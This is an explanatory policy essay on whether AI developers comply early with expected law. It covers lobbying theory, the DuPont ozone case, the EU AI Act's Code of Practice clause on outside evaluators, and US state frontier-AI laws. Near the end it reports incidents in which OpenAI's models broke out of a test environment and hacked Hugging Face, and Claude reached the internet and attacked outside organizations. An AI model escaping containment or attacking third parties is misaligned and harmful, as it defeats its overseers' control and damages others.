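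Comparing leaders with laggards would also help. If legislators simply copied the leaders, only the laggards should change much as the bill moves forward. If expected law is also driving the leaders, they should add practices that appear in the bill but not in their earlier policies. A statute that reproduced an arbitrary feature of one company's framework would suggest copying, while several companies adopting an unusual term from a draft bill would suggest that they were responding to expected law.

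Deleted requirements offer another way to test whether expected law influences developers. If developers had been preparing for California's audits and stopped when the requirement was deleted in September 2025, that would be good evidence that it does. But few would have begun preparing so early for a duty due in 2030. New York's deleted requirement may be more informative if earlier drafts set a nearer date.

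Both accounts may be right, at different times. In 2023, companies that expected regulation promised outside testing. In 2025, California turned part of what they had promised into a duty to disclose. Illinois then required an audit that developers were not yet doing, and they began to look for auditors. If legal endogeneity works here as it did for grievance procedures, practice will shape law again, and whatever the first auditors agree to check and accept as good enough could become what Illinois expects of everyone from 2028.

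## The case that early compliance buys influence, and the case against

A developer that commissions outside tests before the law requires them may want to shape the law as well as prepare for it. The argument that this works is that the people who write rules know less about the technology than the companies they regulate, and would rather borrow a practice that works than invent one that might not. A company that already does what a rule might demand can show them such a practice. The final rule would then resemble what that company does, and cost it less to follow than it costs its rivals.

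The claim that early compliance gives a company influence is stronger than the claim that law copies what labs do, because lawmakers can copy a company that never wanted a law. A company gains influence this way only if its early compliance gets it something it wanted.

### Why drafters might listen

Political scientists have mostly modeled lobbyists as either trading campaign money for votes or persuading legislators with information. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) point out that neither model fits how lobbyists behave. Lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them and so need little persuading. And one careful study put the price of a vote on the 1985 farm bill at about $180 in extra contributions, which seems implausibly low.

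Hall and Deardorff's own explanation is that lobbyists do work that sympathetic legislators have no time to do. A legislator cares about many issues and has a small staff, while a lobbyist specializes in a few. Suppose a legislator has 100 staff hours a month, always splits them in the same proportions, and gives 20 to AI. If Larkfield hands over finished work worth 10 hours, the office in effect has 110 hours and spends 22 of them on AI, so AI gains only 2 of the 10 added hours. But if Larkfield's experts match each staff hour spent on AI with an hour of their own, the same 20 staff hours produce 40 hours of work. Hall and Deardorff think this matching grant is more realistic, because only the legislator's office can advance a bill.

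A tested procedure for outside evaluation would make a good matching grant. Larkfield can supply a model contract, a list of what testers needed to see, and the total cost. With these, the staff can write a bill much faster than they could from scratch.

The theory also limits what Larkfield can expect. Its help goes to legislators who already want a testing law, which makes such a law more likely. If Larkfield started testing to prevent the law, this help works against its aim. Hall and Deardorff also predict that legislators will welcome public interest groups that can't offer money or votes, if their research is useful. The biosecurity firm that tested Larkfield's model also knows how the tests went, and might recommend longer ones to legislators.

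### Why a company might want a costly rule

A rule that raises a company's costs can still raise its profits. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyzes a market with one large firm and many small ones, where the large firm can raise everyone's production costs. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

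Whether this pays depends on five quantities:

- *m*, the rise in the small firms' cost of supplying one more unit
- *a*, the rise in the large firm's average cost per unit
- *h*, the large firm's share of the market
- *e*, the percentage fall in total sales when the price rises by 1 percent
- *f*, the percentage rise in the small firms' output when the price rises by 1 percent

If the large firm keeps its output constant, the strategy is profitable when

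*m / (1 + e / ((1 − h) · f)) > a*

The left side is the rise in the market price. With *h* = 0.5, *e* = 1 and *f* = 2, the price rises by half of *m*. A standard that costs small firms $6 per unit and the large firm $1 would then raise the price by $3 and leave the large firm $2 better off on each unit. If customers were much more willing to go without the product, with *e* = 5, the price would rise by only $1 and the large firm would gain nothing.

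The argument fits AI audits only loosely, because a yearly audit costs about the same however many customers a developer has and so adds little to the cost of serving one more. An audit requirement could help Larkfield mainly by driving out a smaller rival or keeping a new one from entering, which Salop and Scheffman also discuss. Even that effect is weaker in Illinois, which requires audits only of large developers.

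A first mover doesn't have to be large to gain from a standard. If Larkfield files its test records by model and an equally careful rival files them by date, a rule requiring records by model requires no change from Larkfield but makes the rival rebuild its system. In the earlier rule for when to prepare, *s* was the share of a company's preparation that fits the final law. A company that gets its own practice into the law raises its *s* to 1. But drafters might pick the rival's system instead, in which case moving first was a mistake.

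### DuPont and the ozone treaty

The usual industrial example is DuPont, the American company that led the world in making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and electronics cleaning. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed a danger, but meanwhile argued against regulation. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most aerosols, and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998). When the agency proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize an industry alliance against them. The threat of regulation receded, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

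In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986, DuPont called it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions of CFCs" and supported an international agreement to do so. The company also said that, with the right incentives, alternatives could reach the market in volume in about five years.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont saw a commercial opening. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But nobody would pay that price while CFCs were freely available, so it would take a treaty to create the market. DuPont also feared that without a treaty the United States would regulate alone and leave European producers free to carry on, as had happened with aerosols.

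The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required a 50 percent cut in CFCs. In March 1988, within about a week of new findings that ozone loss was already under way, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, treats that announcement as the key event because it split the industry and made tougher rules possible. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

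DuPont did best on HCFCs, the chemically similar but less ozone-damaging compounds it wanted to sell in place of CFCs. The 1990 agreement set only a voluntary end date for them, no later than 2040. Two years later the American delegation won permission to use them in air conditioners for large buildings until 2030. But Congress had already legislated an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used of them, and had put a windfall profits tax on CFCs. The market also disappointed DuPont, because electronics manufacturers, among its most profitable remaining CFC customers, never needed its substitute. They learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to skip the cleaning.

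DuPont was hardly an early complier in the strict sense. In 1986 it had a position and an estimate but no working practice, and it was still making CFCs in 1995. The electronics companies fit the argument better. Worldwide use of the main CFC solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. In 1990 the companies' progress undermined chemical producers' lobbying to keep another solvent, methyl chloroform, out of the treaty, and governments added it. The companies' working practice therefore helped change the rule, though nothing in Falkner's account suggests they had asked for the change.

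### What historians dispute about the case

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, argues in a reply published by Grist (2011) that the threat of regulation led to the development of substitutes. He rejects the popular account that substitutes were ready before the treaty and made regulation easy. He says that DuPont knew no more about alternatives in 1986 than in 1979, because it had done no research in between, and that the important breakthroughs began in early 1988. Smith's figures support his account, since DuPont's research spending on substitutes reached the company's average level only after governments had signed the treaty.

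Parson traces the rumor of a secret DuPont breakthrough to a 1993 article based on interviews at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. He doesn't name the article, but his description fits one by James Maxwell and Sanford Weiner on the British response. By 1997 Maxwell and Briscoe were more careful, writing that DuPont had identified promising chemicals and reporting the breakthrough only as something European producers suspected. That is compatible with most of Parson's account, because a company can know which chemical might work without being close to manufacturing it.

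Historians also disagree about what DuPont wanted in 1987. Smith writes that it lobbied for more aggressive cuts during the treaty negotiations. Parson says that DuPont and the other American firms "screamed bloody murder" at the proposed 50 percent cut, having offered to accept something close to a freeze. Parson is more convincing, because Smith's evidence is a remark from a 1990 congressional hearing about DuPont's position "not much more than about a year ago", which would be after the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe take a middle position, writing that DuPont preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years but accepted the treaty as better than a faster American phase-out.

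If Parson is right, DuPont helped to start a negotiation and then lost control of it.

### Large companies get a hearing anyway

Perhaps rule-makers would have consulted DuPont whatever it did, because it was the largest producer. This objection applies equally to AI developers, and there is good evidence that businesses have influence without complying early.

When an American federal agency makes a rule, it usually publishes a draft, takes written comments and then issues a final version. Yackee and Yackee (2006) tested this process for a bias toward business by analyzing more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of the final rules while other commenters did not, and that the influence of business grew as its share of the comments rose. They compared business with everyone else, so their results can't be used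 to judge whether a company that already follows a proposed rule has more influence than one that doesn't.

Much of this influence may come from taking part in rulemaking. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 EPA rules on toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted most of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials.

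But business does not always win. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports that when policy historians credit interest groups with a major policy change, they often name advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, though business lobbies are far more numerous.

In the ozone case, American carmakers got their way by complying late. They were slow to redesign their air conditioners, and in 1993 they faced a shortage of CFCs for servicing 140 million cars. They lobbied the government, which then asked DuPont to keep producing CFCs for another year.

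### A working practice may invite a stricter rule

A company that shows drafters a practice also shows that it is affordable, so they may treat it as the minimum and ask for more. According to Parson, the American producers felt in 1987 that governments were punishing them "for their good deed" of accepting limited controls.

Something similar happened in Germany, though the leading company there minded less. By late 1988 the CFC producer Hoechst was three years ahead of the treaty's schedule, and in April 1989 it promised to stop production by 1995. Falkner reports that this encouraged the German government to adopt a national plan for a 95 percent cut by the same year and to press the rest of Europe to follow. Hoechst wanted its competitors to face the same deadline.

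Whether a stricter rule hurts an early complier depends on whether the rule helps it sell something else. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFCs by mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. In 1991, when its substitutes were further along, its executives urged the EPA to speed up the phaseout. Strict testing rules don't help an AI developer sell any product unless customers distrust its rivals, so it should worry more than DuPont did about revealing how much testing it can afford.

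### Influence may make the rule worse

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation for themselves and that it then works mainly for their benefit. On this view, early compliance may well give a developer influence over the law, and that would be bad for the public. A developer that already uses three-week tests could persuade lawmakers to require three weeks, even if dangerous capabilities take six weeks to find. The law would look demanding but require no change at that company.

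Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warned that scholars diagnose capture too easily. They wanted scholars to show what the public interest required, that policy had shifted away from it, and that the industry had intended the shift and acted to bring it about. By that standard, a rule that resembles a company's practice is not captured if the practice serves the public interest.

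Refrigerants show how hard the two can be to separate. In 2015 the EPA prohibited some uses of HFCs, which had replaced many CFCs, because HFCs warm the climate. The chemical companies Arkema and Mexichem challenged the agency in court. Honeywell and Chemours, which were selling a newer generation of refrigerants, defended its power to require safer alternatives. Chemours, a DuPont spinoff, was supporting a stricter environmental rule that would also burden its competitors. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours also sought the EPA's help to secure a "level playing field" against natural refrigerants, many of which came from much smaller companies.

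### A test for influence through early compliance

To show that a company gained influence by complying early, the evidence has to establish three things:

1. **A request.** The company asked for a particular provision, or for the removal of one, before the change appeared.
2. **A matching change.** The text moved toward the request between one version and the next.
3. **A reason to credit the practice.** Something indicates that the company's early compliance made the difference, and not its size or its lobbying.

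The third is the hardest to find. Drafters might cite the company's experience as their reason for the change, or the new text might reproduce a detail of the company's procedure that nobody would have chosen independently. The strongest evidence would be a case where two companies of similar size lobbied about equally hard for opposite wordings, and the one with a working practice won.

DuPont's 1986 statement fails at the second step, because the company asked for a limit on emissions and got a 50 percent cut. Its success on HCFCs passes the first two steps, but other producers and the makers of air conditioners were lobbying for the same thing. Hoechst comes closest, because it wanted a common European deadline, and in late 1992 European ministers adopted 1995, the date it had chosen for its own phase-out. But a German parliamentary commission had called for a 95 percent cut before Hoechst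 committed itself to any phase-out, and by 1992 the scientific findings were more alarming and the substitutes were better.

The test will miss some influence because companies make many requests in private, and a bill that a company quietly prevents leaves no text to compare. It will also miss cases like the electronics manufacturers, whose practice changed a rule without any known request. Omitting such cases is acceptable here because the claim that early compliance buys influence is about companies getting what they asked for.

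## What EU law asks of outside evaluators, and how developers met the phased dates

Europe is a good place to look for anticipatory compliance because its rules come closest to requiring outside tests before a model's release. However, the request for outside evaluators is in the voluntary Code of Practice, not in the AI Act.

### What the Act requires and what the Code adds

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers, the companies that put models on the EU market, when their models carry systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 55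 does not mention outside testers, but Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, allows either internal or independent external testing.

The European Commission gives outside evaluators more weight than the recital does. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, calls their involvement "a key element" of assessing and mitigating systemic risks in an October 2026 workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office cites the part of Article 55 on assessing and reducing risk. A provider that does all its testing in-house can still cite the recital.

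Independent experts wrote the Code's Safety and Security chapter for the Commission over nine months, taking comments from providers and civil society groups. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a law of July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus, likewise says that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity." A signatory could therefore keep every promise in the Code and still be fined, though the Commission would find the fine hard to justify.

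### How the evaluator clause works

The clause on outside evaluators, which the drafters reworked between versions, is Appendix 3.5 of the chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text. The clause applies when a signatory does a full risk assessment, which it must do at least once before putting a model on the market. Lighter checks during development, such as automated tests, don't require outside evaluators.

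The clause works one risk at a time. Every signatory must assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- humans losing control of the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior

The company must add any other systemic risks it identifies. For each risk, both outside evaluators and the company's own staff must test the model.

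To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they assess and experience testing models. They also need proper information security and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. For testing teams in general, the Code's examples of adequate expertise include having a relevant doctorate, having designed a widely used test, or having worked in the field for three years.

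The signatory must give these evaluators roughly what a good internal team would get. Where appropriate, that includes the model's internal activations, its raw outputs, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also receive relevant training data, earlier test results and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests. The signatory may not undermine the tests by storing or analyzing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission. The signatory still makes the final decision on whether the risk is acceptable, and the appendix does not require anyone to publish the results.

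A signatory can skip the outside tests in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model the company knows well. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. There must also be no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create a materially different route to disaster or have known differences that would materially raise the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from minor gains that leave the risk materially unchanged.

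The condition on general ability restricts this exemption the most. A new flagship is usually more capable than its predecessor, so the exemption mainly suits smaller and cheaper versions of models that have already gone through the process. However, the exemption has a gap, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it.

The other exemption is for a signatory that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty from the missing test when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Since the signatory makes that decision itself, a shortage of evaluators will not necessarily delay a release.

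### Heron under the clause

Suppose Larkfield has signed the Code and will sell Heron in Europe from 10 December 2026. Its biosecurity firm tested the model for 15 business days in October, five fewer than the Code's example, and covered only the biological part of one risk. Larkfield could argue that 15 days were enough for the firm's method, because the Code does not make 20 a strict minimum. Larkfield would still need outside evaluators for chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers. The appendix does not exclude government testers, so CAISI's work might count as the outside evaluation for cyberattacks if CAISI had enough access and time.

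Tests for the two remaining risks, loss of control and manipulation, must start by 12 November to run for 20 business days and finish the day before release. If Larkfield doesn't know whom to hire and wants to hold a 20-day public call first, the call must open by 15 October, which still leaves no time to negotiate contracts.

Suppose the call finds a qualified evaluator for loss of control but none for manipulation. Larkfield can use the exemption for manipulation and release Heron on the tenth, if it still judges the risk acceptable after allowing for the missing test. But if it only starts looking on 20 November, it can hardly claim to have searched early, and it would have to postpone the European launch or break its promise.

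The following March, Larkfield releases a smaller Heron that scores lower on every benchmark and has the same safeguards. With the original Heron as its reference model, the smaller version probably needs no new outside tests. Larkfield therefore concentrates its expensive preparation on its flagship releases, and has to start looking for evaluators about two months ahead.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

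The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the clause on outside evaluators, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that it created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. He did not single out the clause on outside evaluators, but it fits his second objection, since Article 55 of the Act does not mention outside evaluators.

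The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute site. The American signatories alone would make up a large part of that group.

A provider that refuses the Code must still evaluate its models. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Code still has some force over such a provider, because the Commission recommends in its July 2025 guidelines that the provider compare its measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. The Commission also warns that the provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta, which rejected the Code, could therefore rely on internal testers, but it should expect to explain why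 their work is good enough.

Signatories and non-signatories face the same possible fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, 3 percent would be $60 million, or 60 times the Illinois cap for a first violation. That makes *k*, the cost of being caught unready in the earlier rule for when to prepare, much larger in Europe than in any American state. But the fine is for breaching the Act, so a non-signatory that tested its model thoroughly without outsiders might never owe it.

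### Did the dates hold?

The Act's duties applied to new models from August 2025 but became enforceable only in August 2026. Developers of older models had until August 2027 to comply. The Commission had also announced that during the first year, if signatories did not fully implement the Code at once, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and help them catch up.

The Digital Omnibus postponed other large parts of the Act but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union said it delayed these rules because technical standards and national authorities were late. That reason would have been weak for general-purpose models, which already had a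 finished Code and a single enforcer, the Commission.

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began. Developers of general-purpose models may have hoped for a reprieve until quite late, but they did not get one. This makes Europe a better test than the American states, where lawmakers have changed both dates and duties. A binding duty to evaluate was almost certain throughout. A duty to use outside evaluators was less certain, since any company could do as Meta did.

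### What developers did before enforcement began

Any effect of the Code on developers' behavior should be easiest to see where its requirements were unfamiliar, and manipulation is a good candidate. In September 2025, seven weeks after the duties began to apply, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Safety Framework. The Code uses the same phrase for one of the four risks that signatories must assess, and Google had just signed it. The match suggests a response to the rules, although Google DeepMind had also studied manipulation for its own reasons.

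By contrast, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked category in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its tests for severe dangers, in April 2025. About three months later, it agreed to a Code that requires it to assess manipulation. An outside manipulation test at OpenAI would therefore be much better evidence of the law's influence than another outside test for biological weapons, which OpenAI's own policy already covered.

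Developers named outside evaluators in this period, but that is limited evidence that they were responding to the law. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began to apply. Its system card described work by METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models act on their own, and by Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users or developers. The card presented this work under OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. METR's staff had also tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft and the Code did not exist. In November 2025, Google named Apollo and two security firms, Vaultis and Dreadnode, as independent assessors of Gemini 3, and said it had given the UK's AISI early access. An outsider can't tell from these disclosures whether the evaluators got 20 business days or whether anyone covered all four risks.

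Evidence of the Code's effect may also be missing from the public record. The Code requires signatories to report on their assessments to the AI Office and to give it their safety frameworks unredacted. EU confidentiality rules protect what they send. A company could have commissioned a new outside test to satisfy Appendix 3.5 and described it only in its report to the AI Office. The lack of published results that cite the Code is therefore weak evidence that the Code had no effect.

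Anthropic voluntarily offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to its Mythos model before the Commission's powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said at the time that access for the AI Office would become mandatory in August 2026 where necessary. Anthropic may have been preparing for that. But ENISA does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models, and Anthropic may simply have wanted to help Europe defend its networks.

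### Evaluators who work for the Commission

Developers choose the evaluators discussed so far, but Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks.

The Act is vague about how much access such an evaluation can involve. It mentions access through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code." The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed a draft regulation that specified this access. The institute argued that testing through an API cannot reveal some systemic risks, so evaluators need access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) and the infrastructure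 that runs it.

The final regulation took effect on 10 August 2026 and kept those forms of access. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces it. The Commission can demand weights, source code, access to the hosting infrastructure, and every level of access the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Larkfield could negotiate access terms with its biosecurity firm, but it would have much less room to bargain with the Commission.

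When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contract they have had with the developer, or with another provider, during at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it conflicts with the Code because specialists who do the outside tests that Appendix 3.5 calls for may become harder for the Commission to appoint, and there are few of them. A developer can submit reasoned objections to the Commission's choice.

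The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this when there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it has made a preliminary finding of infringement. Developers therefore have reason to fear a blocked launch in Europe, though probably only in an emergency.

Developers still don't know exactly which evaluators will satisfy the AI Office. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), issued in June, invited specialists to discuss standards for the evaluators that developers hire, separately from the standards for the Commission's own experts. Nineteen organizations attended the workshop on 15 July. The AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. It published its report in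 October, almost three months after enforcement began, and said its views could change.

A company that hired an evaluator in 2025 therefore knew the deadline but not what share of its preparation would fit the final standard (*s* in the earlier rule). The standard may also change again. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November announced a workshop for January 2027 on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's models, staff and documents over an extended period. This would be much more access than 20 business days with one model, but for now it is only under discussion and not required.

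### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office used its new enforcement powers within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests for information. Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

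In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used," as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The regulator was now asking about outside tests under a binding law, even though the detailed commitment to commission them appears only in a voluntary code. This matters for any developer that had not taken the evaluator clause seriously.

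Some companies received no request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with certain developers. This looks like a small reward for early cooperation, though it may only mean that the Commission already had the answers. The American EPA refused to give companies such a reward in its voluntary program on toxic chemicals.

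OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the Code, show the limits of any such reward. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information on how the companies contain and test their models, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as Constantin relates. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

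By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions, which included whether the breaches affected any organizations based in the EU.

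Signing early and volunteering documents did not keep either company out of trouble after a serious incident. Signing may still help, because the AI Act lets the Commission take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission is concerned with containment and risk assessment, and the reports do not suggest that either company's offense was a failure to hire outside evaluators. A developer might therefore sensibly spend more on making its test environment secure.

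The AI Office also has limited staff for this work. Agence Europe put the number at 140, with 40 working on AI safety. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had backed a call for 200, with 100 in the safety unit. A developer whose models have stayed out of the news may reasonably expect a long wait before anyone checks how it chose its evaluators.

### The dispute over research

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act does not cover the two incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. Some lawyers say this means the Commission has no authority over either incident, because both happened during tests.

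According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act offers some support for a broad reading, because its exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's computers has acted in the real world. The companies can answer that they never intended to test in those conditions.

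The strength of the Commission's case may depend on which models escaped and when. If a model was already on sale in Europe, its provider can't easily describe a later test as pre-release research. If the model was unreleased, the Commission would have a harder case and might have to show that the provider failed to take account of the incident when it later put the model on the market. OpenAI may also have an argument about timing, since it disclosed its breach in July, before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August.

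If the companies won, they would probably still have to evaluate their models. Article 55 applies to a provider once its model is on the market, and the Commission can then ask what tests it carried out, including those before release. Larkfield could not sell an untested Heron in Europe and excuse the missing tests as research. But the Commission would have less say over how safely developers and any outsiders they hire run tests before release.

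## What California, New York and Illinois require

The three American states with frontier AI laws ask for less outside testing than the EU's voluntary Code does. All three make large developers disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing a model, and Illinois also requires a yearly compliance audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
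| Outside tests of a model | Disclose the extent | Disclose the extent | Disclose the extent |
| Outside audit of the company | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What developers must publish

Two clauses of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), deal with outside assessors. The first requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and using them to check its safeguards. The second requires it to report, for each new or substantially modified frontier model, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved," along with summaries of the risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers publish a shorter report, on matters such as the release date and intended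 uses, and need not mention outside assessors.

A large developer must follow its own framework, so any promise of outside testing in it is binding. Suppose a large developer's framework says that outside biosecurity specialists will get three weeks to test every new flagship model. Skipping that testing would then break California law, even though the law itself doesn't require it.

Larkfield can also withdraw the promise. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a changed framework. Read literally, this would allow Larkfield to drop the promise on 1 December, release an untested model on 10 December and announce the change on 31 December. But SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements by a developer about its framework, and leaving the old promise online in the meantime might count as one, so a careful lawyer would tell Larkfield to publish the change first.

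The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's disclosure clause word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. That is nearly right, but New York requires developers to describe their practices "in detail."

A bigger difference is that New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements without new legislation. The office could perhaps make Larkfield name its evaluators or state how many days they had. It probably couldn't order the tests themselves, because its power covers only what companies report and publish. A developer preparing for New York therefore can't tell from the statute alone everything it may eventually have to disclose.

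Even specialists can lose track of which text is final. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a July memo from the law firm Skadden, gave New York's thresholds as $100 million in computing costs and 100 people harmed, but neither figure is in the amended act.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section." A company that first qualifies as a large developer after that date has 90 days to comply.

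The section covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risks from a company's internal use of its models, and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor therefore checks that Larkfield's framework addresses the ten topics the statute lists, that the company followed it, and that the company's reports were complete and truthful. The duties to report safety incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so they appear to fall outside the audit.

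Illinois's audit clause does not require the auditor to test a model, although DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. If Larkfield releases four models in 2028, it still needs only one audit.

Illinois requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring such people. The state doesn't license auditors or approve the developer's choice of auditor. The Act's penalties apply only to developers, even if an auditor does careless work.

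Neither Larkfield nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and Larkfield may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest." If the term means only shares and loans, a firm that earns most of its income advising Larkfield could still audit it. So could the biosecurity firm that tested Heron, even though it would be checking whether Larkfield had used the firm's own services as promised. The audit report must at least list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

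Larkfield must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies or notes.

### What the public and the state learn

The auditor must report whether the company "substantially complied," describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it gave senior staff real authority to carry out the framework. The lead auditor signs the report.

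The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. State officials can ask for further access, but the Act also allows the developer to redact what it gives them. The developer keeps the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, so the attorney general might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit.

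The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have an audit done or publish a required document, misleads the public, or breaks its own framework. A bad audit is not itself a violation. The penalty depends on severity, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation is only 0.15 percent of Larkfield's yearly revenue.

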